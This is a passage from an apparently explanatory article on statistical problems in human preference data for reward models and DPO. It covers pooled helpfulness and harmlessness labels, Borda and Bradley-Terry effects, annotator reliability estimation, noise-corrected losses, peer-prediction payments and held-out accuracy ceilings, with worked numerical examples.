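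The researchers also studied a real case of pooling, Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the reward model's input doesn't include whether an annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. The model trained on both did so for 25.1%, a compromise that neither group of annotators had been asked to make.

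### A case where the middle option wins

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which almost nobody's strong favourite comes first. Three equally large groups compare short, medium and long summaries. Within each group, people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
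|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because it wins both of its pairings. Against the short summary, people who want detail and people who slightly prefer medium each choose medium with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, while people who want brevity choose it with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%. The average is 50.3%, and it is the same against the long summary.

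The logistic function causes this reversal because it flattens out. A lead of 1 point moves a group's vote 23 percentage points away from an even split, but a lead of 3 points moves it only 45. Two groups with mild preferences therefore slightly outweigh one with a preference three times as strong.

The reward model would score medium summaries only 0.013 points above short ones, but the effect on the language model could be larger. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training on the learned scores would raise the odds of a medium summary against a short one by about 14%. Training on the average rewards would instead make those odds 28 times smaller. It would take roughly 100,000 comparisons to distinguish 50.3% from an even split, so a smaller dataset might well put another length first.

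The average reward is also open to question as a standard. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 4-point lead means a group's members choose one length very consistently. Treating this as a measure of how much they care, and comparing it between groups, requires a further assumption. Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the natural way to combine the groups' rewards, but show that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to learn it.

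### Changing the winner by changing the alternatives

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups and three responses. To make their case concrete, suppose the responses explain Schrödinger's cat and the groups judging them are physicists and beginners.

| Group | Technical | Simple | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
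| Physicists | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Beginners | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The simple explanation has the highest average and narrowly beats the technical one, with 50.2% of the votes. But the technical explanation beats the mixed one 57.5% of the time, while the simple one beats it 52.0% of the time. If the mixed explanation makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two appear equally often, the simple explanation has the highest Borda count. If the mixed explanation's share rises to 4%, the technical one overtakes it. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences have, and collecting more votes wouldn't remove the effect.

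The margins in this example are about a tenth of a percentage point or less. If all three explanations appear equally often, the technical one leads by a wider margin, 52.4% to 50.7%. Developers routinely change the sampling, for instance when they collect new comparisons with responses from their latest model, as Meta did every week for Llama 2.

Shirali and colleagues give a more realistic example, using a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the option next to "not at all likely" first, although it was only each group's second or third choice, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options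 changed the Borda winner. The rewards came from a model of how people choose, not from direct comparisons, and the survey asked about people's own plans. The example therefore shows that realistic divisions of opinion can produce the effect, but not how often it occurs in preference datasets.

### Does the Bradley-Terry model fit real votes?

The explanations of Schrödinger's cat also show how a population can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each group within it follows the model. The model gives each response one score, and those scores determine the odds for every pair. Given how often the technical and simple explanations each beat the mixed one, the model implies that the technical one beats the simple one about 55% of the time. It actually wins 49.8% of the time, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three results.

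When choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the scores that fit best, giving more weight to the pairs that appear more often. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the model and one that didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so more data would not eliminate the larger error.

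Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for such violations in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), whose leaderboard gives each language model one Bradley-Terry score. They drew on an old criticism of Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. People comparing two recordings of the same piece can focus on the few details that differ, so the better recording may win more often than its general appeal would suggest. Votes between similar language models might show the same pattern.

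Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters beat the 8-billion version in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across all the models, votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive in log-odds as the scores implied, so a predicted 70% win rate would become about 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of a model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Newer votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but with less precision.

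The size of the effect for versions depends on how one treats ties, which are more common between related models. Counting all ties lowers the factor from 1.37 to 1.21. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, since about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore rank models well overall and still give a wrong estimate of how often one particular model beats another.

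It is less certain that reward models have the same problem. The Arena score describes a language model's performance across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Two language models from the same family may be strong and weak on the same prompts, which would distort the odds only when votes from different prompts are combined. To test Luce's axiom more directly, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose between two or three answers and checked whether adding a near-copy of one answer mainly took votes from the original. It did when they pooled choices across prompts, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 on average. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, which could be due to chance, although two of the four models showed a clear effect.

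The closest evidence from reward-model data comes from the human comparisons of summaries that OpenAI published in 2020. When both summaries came from the same model, votes were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied. The training part of that data, taken alone, did not show the effect, so Bakshi and colleagues treat its extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

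## Can a mistaken label be told apart from an unusual taste?

Suppose 70% of the labels on the necklace pair favour the short reply, A, and 30% favour the long reply, B. Two different populations could have produced these labels. In the first, everyone has the same weak preference and picks A with probability 0.7 each time. In the second, 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. With only one label per person, we can't tell which population the labels came from, however many people take part.

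Asking each person twice separates them.

| One person's two answers | Everyone picks A with probability 0.7 | 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 49% | 70% |
| One of each | 42% | 0% |
| B both times | 9% | 30% |

When asked the same question twice, people in the first population give the same answer 58% of the time, and people in the second always do. This assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer and stick to it, the first population will look like the second.

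A label for B is a chance departure from a shared preference in the first population and an accurate report of a minority taste in the second. But asking the same people again can't show whether a consistent choice rests on a mistake. People who pick the long reply because they believe its false claim about tarnish will pick it every time, just as people who want more detail will.

Several methods for handling disagreement don't need repeats. They assume that every pair has a true label and use the labels to estimate it.

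### Estimating error rates and true labels together

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate hidden true labels and each annotator's error rates at the same time. It has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treating the guesses as correct, calculate how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is A, and how often when it is B.
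3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label, so that accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five annotators label the same 100 pairs, each containing a short and a long reply in random order. Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina prefer short replies, but each mistakenly picks the long one on 10 pairs, and no two of them make this mistake on the same pair. Eve prefers long replies and picks them on 90 pairs. On the other 10, the long reply rambles, and all five annotators pick the short one.

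The majority picks the short reply on all 100 pairs, so step 1 makes it the true label for each. Step 2 gives the first four annotators an accuracy of 90% and Eve 10%. In step 3, Ana's vote multiplies the odds of the reply she chose by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Eve's vote for the long reply multiplies the odds of the *short* reply by 9, because she is estimated to be wrong nine times in ten.

| Votes for the short reply | Pairs | Probability that the short reply is the true label |
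|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (one slip, and Eve disagrees) | 40 | 99.86% |
| 4 of 5 (only Eve disagrees) | 50 | 99.998% |
| 5 of 5 | 10 | 99.86% |

So the method is more certain about the pairs where only Eve disagrees than about those where all five agree. Another round barely changes these numbers. Eve may be the most careful of the five, but her score is far below the 50% that someone clicking at random would get.

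The method rates the four as more accurate than Eve only because it starts from a majority vote. If the long reply were the true label on every pair, Eve's accuracy would be 90% and the others' 10%, and the observed labels would be exactly as probable.

Eve's score of 10% suggests a different taste or a misread instruction, because carelessness between two options pulls accuracy towards 50%, not below it. When someone disagrees with the majority on only some pairs, the score can't distinguish taste from carelessness. Someone who shares the majority's taste on 60% of pairs and has the opposite taste on the rest scores 60%. So does someone who clicks at random on 80% of pairs and agrees with the majority on the others. Having both label the pairs again would reveal the difference, since the first would repeat every choice and the second only 60% of them.

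### Reliability scores for preference labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the same steps to preference labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows three possible true labels for each pair (the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie) and drops pairs whose most probable true label is a tie. An annotator's reliability score is her estimated accuracy, averaged over the three true labels.

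RGPO then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. It measures agreement on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. If the five annotators above counted equally, a four-to-one vote would have an agreement of 0.28. If Eve is the dissenter and votes are weighted by her score of 0.1 and the others' 0.9, agreement rises to 0.82, so a pair on which she steadily disagrees looks close to a consensus.

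Huang and colleagues describe the hidden preference as a statistical estimate that combines diverse annotations, and say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer. In a lay summary for the conference, they also acknowledge that people may have different standards. But their calculation lowers an annotator's score for any steady departure from the estimated preference, whatever its cause.

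RGPO improved most of the benchmark results. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Part of the change came from dropping more pairs, since ties rose from 12% of pairs under a simple vote to 29%. A language model judges which response wins on AlpacaEval, so a higher score means that the trained model came closer to the judge's standard. The score would rise whether RGPO had removed mistakes or minority tastes.

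HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as one person. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but different people may have filled the same position. Training with these estimates still improved most results, so at least some of the benefit may not depend on finding unreliable people.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, extend the idea to pairs with a single label by using the language model in training as a second opinion. If the annotator's reliability is η and the model gives probability p to the response she chose, the probability that her label is correct is

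w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives her choice a probability p of 5%, w is 0.32. The usual loss would push the model towards her choice with a force of 1 − p, or 0.95. RE-PO reduces this force to w − p, or about 0.27, so an unusual but sincere choice loses most of its influence. An annotator's estimated reliability can also fall below one half, as Eve's could if the model had learned the majority's taste. In that case w is smaller than p, and her labels push the model away from the responses she chose.

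Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates by reversing labels at random in copies of a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the true rates. Because those reversals were mistakes by design, the test doesn't show what happens to annotators like Eve. Cao and colleagues also cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Annotators in preference projects usually disagree at about the same rate, so many of those pairs could reflect differences in taste.

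### Losses that correct for label noise

Another approach ignores who gave each label and corrects the loss for an assumed rate of mistakes. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with the same probability ε, which is below one half. If ℓ(A,B) is the usual loss for a label recording that A beat B, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(A,B) − εℓ(B,A)] / (1 − 2ε)

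The second term subtracts some of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. Suppose the original label is A, and the dataset records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two outcomes cancels the ℓ(B,A) terms and leaves ℓ(A,B) with the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The corrected loss therefore equals, on average, the loss under the original label.

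Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, 70% of people really do prefer A, and the developer sets ε to 0.3. Each label for A contributes 1.75ℓ(A,B) − 0.75ℓ(B,A), and each label for B contributes 1.75ℓ(B,A) − 0.75ℓ(A,B). The average is

0.7 × [1.75ℓ(A,B) − 0.75ℓ(B,A)] + 0.3 × [1.75ℓ(B,A) − 0.75ℓ(A,B)] = ℓ(A,B)

This is the loss for a unanimous vote. The correction has removed the 30% who prefer B, and the best score gap is infinite.

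Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compare their loss with an older method, label smoothing, which adds the second term instead of subtracting it, giving (1 − ε)ℓ(A,B) + εℓ(B,A). The two methods move a model's predictions in opposite directions.

| Labels for A | Best prediction, usual loss | Corrected loss, ε = 0.3 | Smoothed loss, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 54% |
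| 70% | 70% | 100% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | No minimum | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | No minimum | 70% |

"No minimum" means that the corrected loss falls without limit as the score gap grows.

The labels on a single pair don't determine ε, the rate of mistaken labels. A 70% share for A fits a public divided 70 to 30 that makes no mistakes, a public divided 75 to 25 with ε = 0.1, or a unanimous public with ε = 0.3. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their proofs and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

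Votes on other pairs can put an upper limit on ε, the rate at which chance reverses labels. If chance reverses 30% of labels on every pair, no response should win more than 70% of a large vote. A pair that splits 95 to 5 would therefore show that ε is at most 0.05, provided the rate is the same for every pair. A developer could also estimate ε from pairs with checkable answers. If annotators got 5% of those wrong, correcting for that rate would raise a 70% share only to about 72%. But people may make more mistakes on long or technical responses than on simple checks.

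### When is it reasonable to assume a true label?

The assumption suits pairs like the $100 jacket, where arithmetic determines the answer, and pairs that annotators judge by a detailed guideline. If Eve keeps picking long replies under a guideline that favours short ones, she has probably misread it, and the developer can use her low score to see that she needs retraining.

Even on these pairs, Dawid and Skene's method works only if the majority is usually right and annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose a project contains many questions like the one about the jacket, and four of the five annotators always assume that a 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out. The method would treat their answer as the true label and rate the fifth, who did the arithmetic, as unreliable. On such questions, checking a few answers directly is safer than estimating them from votes.

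For the necklace pair, the method estimates what most annotators in a particular group prefer. That can be useful, but an annotator's low reliability score then measures how far their taste is from the group's as well as how careless they are.

### What anonymous labels can't reveal

If the dataset doesn't record which labels came from the same person, no number of labels is enough to determine some facts about the population, such as its average reward. Suppose 80% of people pick A seven times in eight, which corresponds to a score lead of about 1.95, and the other 20% have a lead of 10 points for B and practically always pick it. A wins 70% of the votes, just as it would if everyone had a lead of 0.85 for A. But in the divided population, B leads by an average of 0.44 points.

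Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward. Their proof covers any choice model in which the probability changes smoothly with the reward gap, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a similar one wouldn't help. They also prove that the standard kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss over the data, can't estimate the variance of reward gaps across people. A developer therefore can't measure how divided people are and correct for it.

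Linking just two labels from each person removes the second obstacle. The share of people who pick A both times, minus the square of A's vote share, is the variance in people's individual chances of picking A. In the first population at the start of this section, that is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. In the second, it is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21, the largest value possible with a 70% vote. Shirali and colleagues convert this into a variance of reward gaps and use that to approximately correct DPO. The two labels can come from different pairs, because a model can learn from them how a person's choices on different pairs are related. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator would therefore be enough, but many public datasets don't include one.

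Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much the missing information can cost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the utility gap multiplied by β. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves. If each person gives one label, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

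(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a person picks a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. This means there is some population for which the best policy would give people at least about 2.5 times as much utility on average as the trained policy. Typical losses may be much smaller. Collecting more labels per person doesn't remove the bound for standard RLHF, which pools the labels without regard to who gave them.

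### How many repeats are enough?

If each person compared the same two responses many times, their choices would reveal the size of their reward gap. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats it takes to rank language models by average utility. In its setting, a context is one user with one task, and the user compares the same two models d times. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper proves that d has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this many repeats is also enough if the number of contexts is large. Each tenfold decrease in Δ therefore adds the same number of repeats, which depends on β.

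Their proof that this is enough uses a way of writing the reward gap as a sum. If a person picks A with probability p, her reward gap is

log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + ...

The chance that she picks A k times in a row is p^k. Averaged over people, the kth term is therefore the difference between the share who pick A k times in a row and the share who pick B k times in a row, divided by k. With d answers per person, we can estimate the first d terms, and the rest shrink quickly unless people are close to certain.

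For example, the medium summary beat the short one with 50.3% of the votes from the previous section's three groups of readers, who preferred different lengths of summary, although its average reward was a third of a point lower.

| Answers per person | Estimated average lead of the medium summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.006 |
| 2 | +0.010 |
| 3 | −0.004 |
| 10 | −0.157 |
| No limit | −0.333 |

With this estimate, three answers per person are enough to get the sign right only if hundreds of thousands of people take part, because −0.004 is so close to zero. Ten answers per person give a much clearer result.

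Any other method would also need repeats. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations with the same averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d therefore produce the same data. With one answer per person, the data depend only on the average of p, which is why the two populations at the start look identical. But utility depends on log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so its average can favour A in one population and B in the other.

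The number of repeats needed still depends heavily on the method. Estimating each person's utility gap within its allowed range and averaging the results requires the number of repeats to grow at least as fast as 1/Δ², so a tenfold smaller gap takes about a hundred times as many. This is because estimates can err only towards the middle when the true gap is at the edge of the range. Aiyer and Shao's best method instead draws the number of repeats at random for each context. In one of their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context on average, although a few contexts needed many more.

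Real platforms collect very different data. Chatbot Arena's dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Users write their own prompts, so even one user's votes will often come from different contexts. More votes of this kind make win rates more precise but don't provide repeated answers from the same person to the same comparison. The proofs also assume that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if the annotator remembers the two responses.

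### Checking annotators without an answer key

A company that hires annotators also needs to know which of them are attentive. It can compare an annotator's choices with her colleagues', show her some pairs twice, or include a few pairs with known answers. The next table shows how five kinds of annotator would do on these checks on average. It assumes that 70% of their colleagues always pick the shorter response and 30% always pick the longer one, and that the longer response is correct in half of the pairs with known answers.

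| Annotator | Agrees with a random colleague | Repeats her own choice | Correct on a planted arithmetic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the short reply | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Always prefers the long reply | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Weakly prefers the short reply (70%) | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the longer reply without reading | 30% | 100% | 50% |

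Scoring annotators by their agreement with colleagues penalises honest minority tastes most. Someone who always prefers the longer reply scores worse than someone who clicks at random. Repeating pairs to check for consistency doesn't penalise her, but it does penalise people with weak preferences, and anyone can pass by following a simple rule. Planted pairs that test arithmetic separate attentive from inattentive annotators here, whatever their taste.

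Preference projects can't always use planted arithmetic questions to check annotators, because annotators may recognise them as tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that planted items should look like ordinary ones and have nearly certain answers, because when people are evenly split on a pair, a careful choice looks the same as a random one. They suggest using the pairs a reward model is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched more than 90% of the human labels for the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

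They then tested 90 annotators with such planted preference pairs and with planted instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every planted pair right were more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the one found with the planted instructions.

Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs can only measure agreement with existing labels, so shared taste could explain part of this gap. A reward model may also be confident about a pair because nearly everyone in its training data had the same taste. If 95% of attentive people choose the expected response on each of ten planted items, and their choices are independent across items, only about 60% of them will get all ten right. Planted items are fairest to people with minority tastes when the wrong response contains a clear factual error or ignores the request.

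*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares checking annotators against an expert with giving them the same pairs again. In its model, an annotator judges some share of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Suppose careful annotators and the expert each independently have a 70% chance of picking the short reply. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. Telling the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, would take roughly 10,000 pairs checked against the expert.

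Repeating pairs can be far more efficient than the expert check. If attentive people never changed their minds, the two annotators would repeat 100% and 90% of their choices, and about 30 repeated pairs would be enough to tell them apart. But real annotators do change their minds. With the 68% repeat rate from the small three-day retest described earlier, the two rates become 68% and 64.4%, and telling the annotators apart takes about 1,900 pairs. That is still fewer than the expert check needs in this example, but many more than most projects repeat.

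### Paying annotators to report honestly

Bonuses for agreement also give people with minority tastes a reason to lie. Suppose everyone knows that the short reply's vote share is either 60% or 80%, and that both are equally likely. Someone who prefers the long reply can treat her own taste as mild evidence for 60%, but she still expects a random colleague to pick the short reply 67% of the time. If she earns a dollar for matching that colleague, she will earn more on average by reporting the short reply.

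In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed an alternative called peer prediction, which pays an annotator for how well her report predicts a colleague's, even if the two differ. In this example, the company would calculate a 71% chance that the colleague picks the short reply if the annotator reports the short one, and a 67% chance if the annotator reports the long one. It would then pay her according to the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the colleague's actual choice.

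Her expected score is −0.637 if she honestly reports preferring the long reply and −0.642 if she lies. The difference is tiny, but the company can make it matter by scaling up the payments. Peer prediction removes the incentive to hide a minority taste, but it may still leave some penalty for having one. Someone who honestly reports preferring the short reply expects −0.598, because her colleagues are easier to predict.

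The company can calculate these scores only if it knows what annotators believe about one another. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) removes this requirement by asking people both to answer and to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If the short reply's true vote share is 60% in the same example, people's predictions for the long reply average about 30.4%, but 40% choose it. Each person who chose it earns log(0.40/0.304), or about 0.27, while those who chose the short reply lose about 0.15. If the true share is 80%, the short reply earns the bonus. An honest minority can therefore do well, but annotators have to answer an extra question about every pair.

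Preference labeling is one application proposed in recent work on peer prediction. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual guarantee is only that honesty gives an annotator the best average score. If a scheme pays a bonus for scores above a threshold, another strategy may give a better chance of earning it. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, that honesty should give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any threshold, and observe that no existing mechanism meets it without strong assumptions.

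Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, meet this requirement by paying annotators for agreement. Annotators rank several items, and each earns more for every pair that she and another randomly chosen annotator put in the same order. The proof assumes that the items have an underlying order and that each annotator is more likely than not to see any two of them in the right order. These assumptions allow annotators to differ in accuracy, but not to have lasting opposite tastes. Chen and colleagues warn that, without such conditions, paying for agreement encourages people to hide views they expect to be in the minority.

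In tests of the payments on simulated rankings and on a real dataset of people's preferences among kinds of sushi, honest rankings tended to earn more. This can be true for the group as a whole but not for every member, so people with unusual tastes could still earn less by ranking honestly. If Eve's colleagues all preferred short replies, she would earn more by ranking the short ones first, even if she preferred long ones.

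## What does accuracy on held-out comparisons measure?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which estimates how often the model gives the higher score to the response that an annotator picked. This differs from accuracy in classifying photographs of moles, which estimates how often a model is right. Annotators often pick different responses from the same pair, so even a model that predicted exactly what share of people preferred each one would fail to match many labels. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be excellent on a dataset where annotators often disagree and poor on one where they mostly agree.

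### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a share p of a population prefers response A to response B, and each test label comes from one person drawn at random. A model that picks A matches the label with probability p, and one that picks B matches it with probability 1 − p, so no model can do better than max(p, 1 − p). If 70% of people prefer the short necklace reply, the best possible accuracy on that pair is 70%. The accuracy ceiling for a test set is the average of this limit over all its pairs.

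Developers rarely know p for each pair, but inter-annotator agreement narrows down the ceiling. Let m be the larger share, max(p, 1 − p). Two random annotators choose the same response with probability m² + (1 − m)². This is never more than m, because always siding with the majority matches a random annotator at least as often as a second random annotator would. The ceiling therefore can't be lower than the agreement rate. For a given agreement rate a, the ceiling is highest when every pair is equally divided, and then

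m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, this gives 83.9%. If some pairs are more divided than others, the ceiling is lower.

| Pairs in the test set | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% | 73% |
| Half split 95 to 5, half split 67 to 33 | 73% | 81% |
| Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 73% | 84% |

Inter-annotator agreement is not a ceiling on a model's accuracy, though people often treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another, especially if the annotators are noisy and apply different criteria. If a reward model matches 78% of labels when annotators match 73% of each other's, it may only have learned to side with the majority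 more consistently than any one person does, rather than become a better judge.

The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on how the developer makes the test labels. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that picks A will match 70% of individual labels but 84% of majority labels from panels of five. Accuracies from projects that combine votes differently therefore aren't comparable.

A model that is given each labeller's identity can exceed the accuracy ceiling for anonymous labels. If 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B, such a model could reach 100%. But inconsistent choices limit even a personalised model. If someone repeats 68% of her choices, the rate in the small retest described earlier, the same formula gives a ceiling between 68% and 80% for predicting them, ignoring ties.

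### A formula that assumes a true label

The same arithmetic appears in work that treats disagreement as error. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, asked 203 travel experts to compare itineraries, with three experts judging each of 1,468 pairs. The experts could choose either itinerary or say that neither was satisfactory, and two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time. To find the "human reliability ceiling", Qu and colleagues assume that each pair has a true label. Every expert gives it with probability r, and otherwise gives one of the other K − 1 answers at random. Two experts then agree with probability

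r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

With three possible answers and 71.69% agreement, r is 83.9%. With two possible answers, this symmetric-noise formula is the same as the one for an equally divided population, with r in place of m. The two-answer formula also happens to give 83.9% when agreement is 73%.

Suppose each pair has a true label and annotators give it 84% of the time. A model that matches 84% of their labels may be right every time, in which case the other 16% are annotators' mistakes. Now suppose there is no true label and 84% of people prefer A on every pair. A model with the same accuracy disagrees with 16% of the choices, but each of those choices may be a correct record of what somebody wanted. Held-out accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which one applies.

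Qu and colleagues check their assumption by using it to predict how often all three experts agree. The prediction is 59.4%, and the actual figure is 59.0%. But the rate at which pairs of experts agree nearly determines this figure, whatever causes the disagreement. Pairwise agreement was 71.69%, which would imply 57.5% unanimity if no itinerary pair had received three different answers. A few three-way splits account for the remaining 1.5 percentage points. Answers from experts with lasting differences in taste would pass the check just as easily. A true label is also harder to assume here because Qu and colleagues had already removed itineraries that failed checkable requirements, such as opening hours, so that experts would concentrate on subjective quality.

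The paper's own scoring method matched 60.29% of the expert labels. The paper then uses the formula to convert this to 68.9% agreement with the hidden truth. This correction is too large even on the paper's own assumptions, because the 60.29% is agreement with the majority of three experts, which is wrong less often than a single expert. In a two-option version of the calculation, the majority would be right 93% of the time, and the adjusted figure would be about 62%.

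### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

With many votes on every pair, a developer could calculate the accuracy ceiling directly by averaging the larger vote share across pairs. In classification, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed the equivalent method of averaging the smaller share to estimate the lowest possible error rate. With few votes per item, the estimated ceiling tends to be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that observed vote shares never overstate the lowest possible error on average.

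A small panel usually looks more united than the population it came from. If people are evenly divided on a pair, a panel of five still can't split evenly, so at least 60% of the panel will favour one response. With two annotators, the observed share favouring a response can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If they agree on 73% of pairs, the larger share averages 0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 50%, or 86.5%, which is above the highest accuracy ceiling compatible with 73% agreement.

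An estimate of the accuracy ceiling can also be too low if the votes and the test labels come from different tasks. Ushio and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its original labels in effect describe the full-size pictures, but a later project collected about 50 votes on each shrunken picture, which is harder to recognise. The error rate estimated from those votes was higher than the rate a good classifier had already achieved on the original labels. Similarly, preference votes from one group of annotators, working under one set of instructions, don't give a ceiling for labels from another.

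### The designers in TASTE

Small panels can change what a result seems to show. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared posters, logos and other graphics made by four image generators. Two panels of five designers judged nine criteria between them, such as typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts with six pairs of images each, for a total of 4,320 pairs across the nine criteria.

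The designers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues report rank correlations, which can be converted into the share of pairs that two people put in the same order. That share was about 58% for the designers, compared with 57% for people ranking sushi, 61% for people rating films and 65% for people ranking photo-style images from the best generators in an older dataset.

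Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on these judgments. It matched the majority of the five designers on 61.1% of held-out pairs, and they compare this with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. They describe that ceiling as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but they calculate it by dividing the number of votes for the winner by five. Each designer's own vote therefore helps to decide the majority that she is tested against. By this measure, five people tossing coins would score 68.75%. (The paper gives 62.5% for random choices, which is actually how often five coin tosses split 3–2.)

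We can recalculate the figure from the published splits with the designer's own vote left out. On a unanimous pair, she always agrees with the other four. On a 4–1 pair, the four designers in the majority agree with the rest of the panel and the fifth doesn't, so the average is 80%. On a 3–2 pair, leaving out one of the three in the majority produces a 2–2 tie, worth half a point, and leaving out one of the other two produces a 3–1 majority against her. The average is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, where the published method gives 60%. Over all pairs,

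0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

The 3–2 pairs account for the whole difference, and they make up almost half of the data. If people choose by tossing a coin, the corrected calculation gives exactly 50%, as it should.

The model's 61.1% is therefore close to a typical designer's score, not 13 points below it. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the model predicted the majority of five designers and each left-out designer predicted the majority of four. A fair test needs a sixth designer who judges the same pairs and is scored against the same five votes. Nobody has run this test, but the splits show how often two designers agree and how often four all agree, and these rates nearly determine the result. The estimates below assume that the sixth designer comes from the same pool as the other five.

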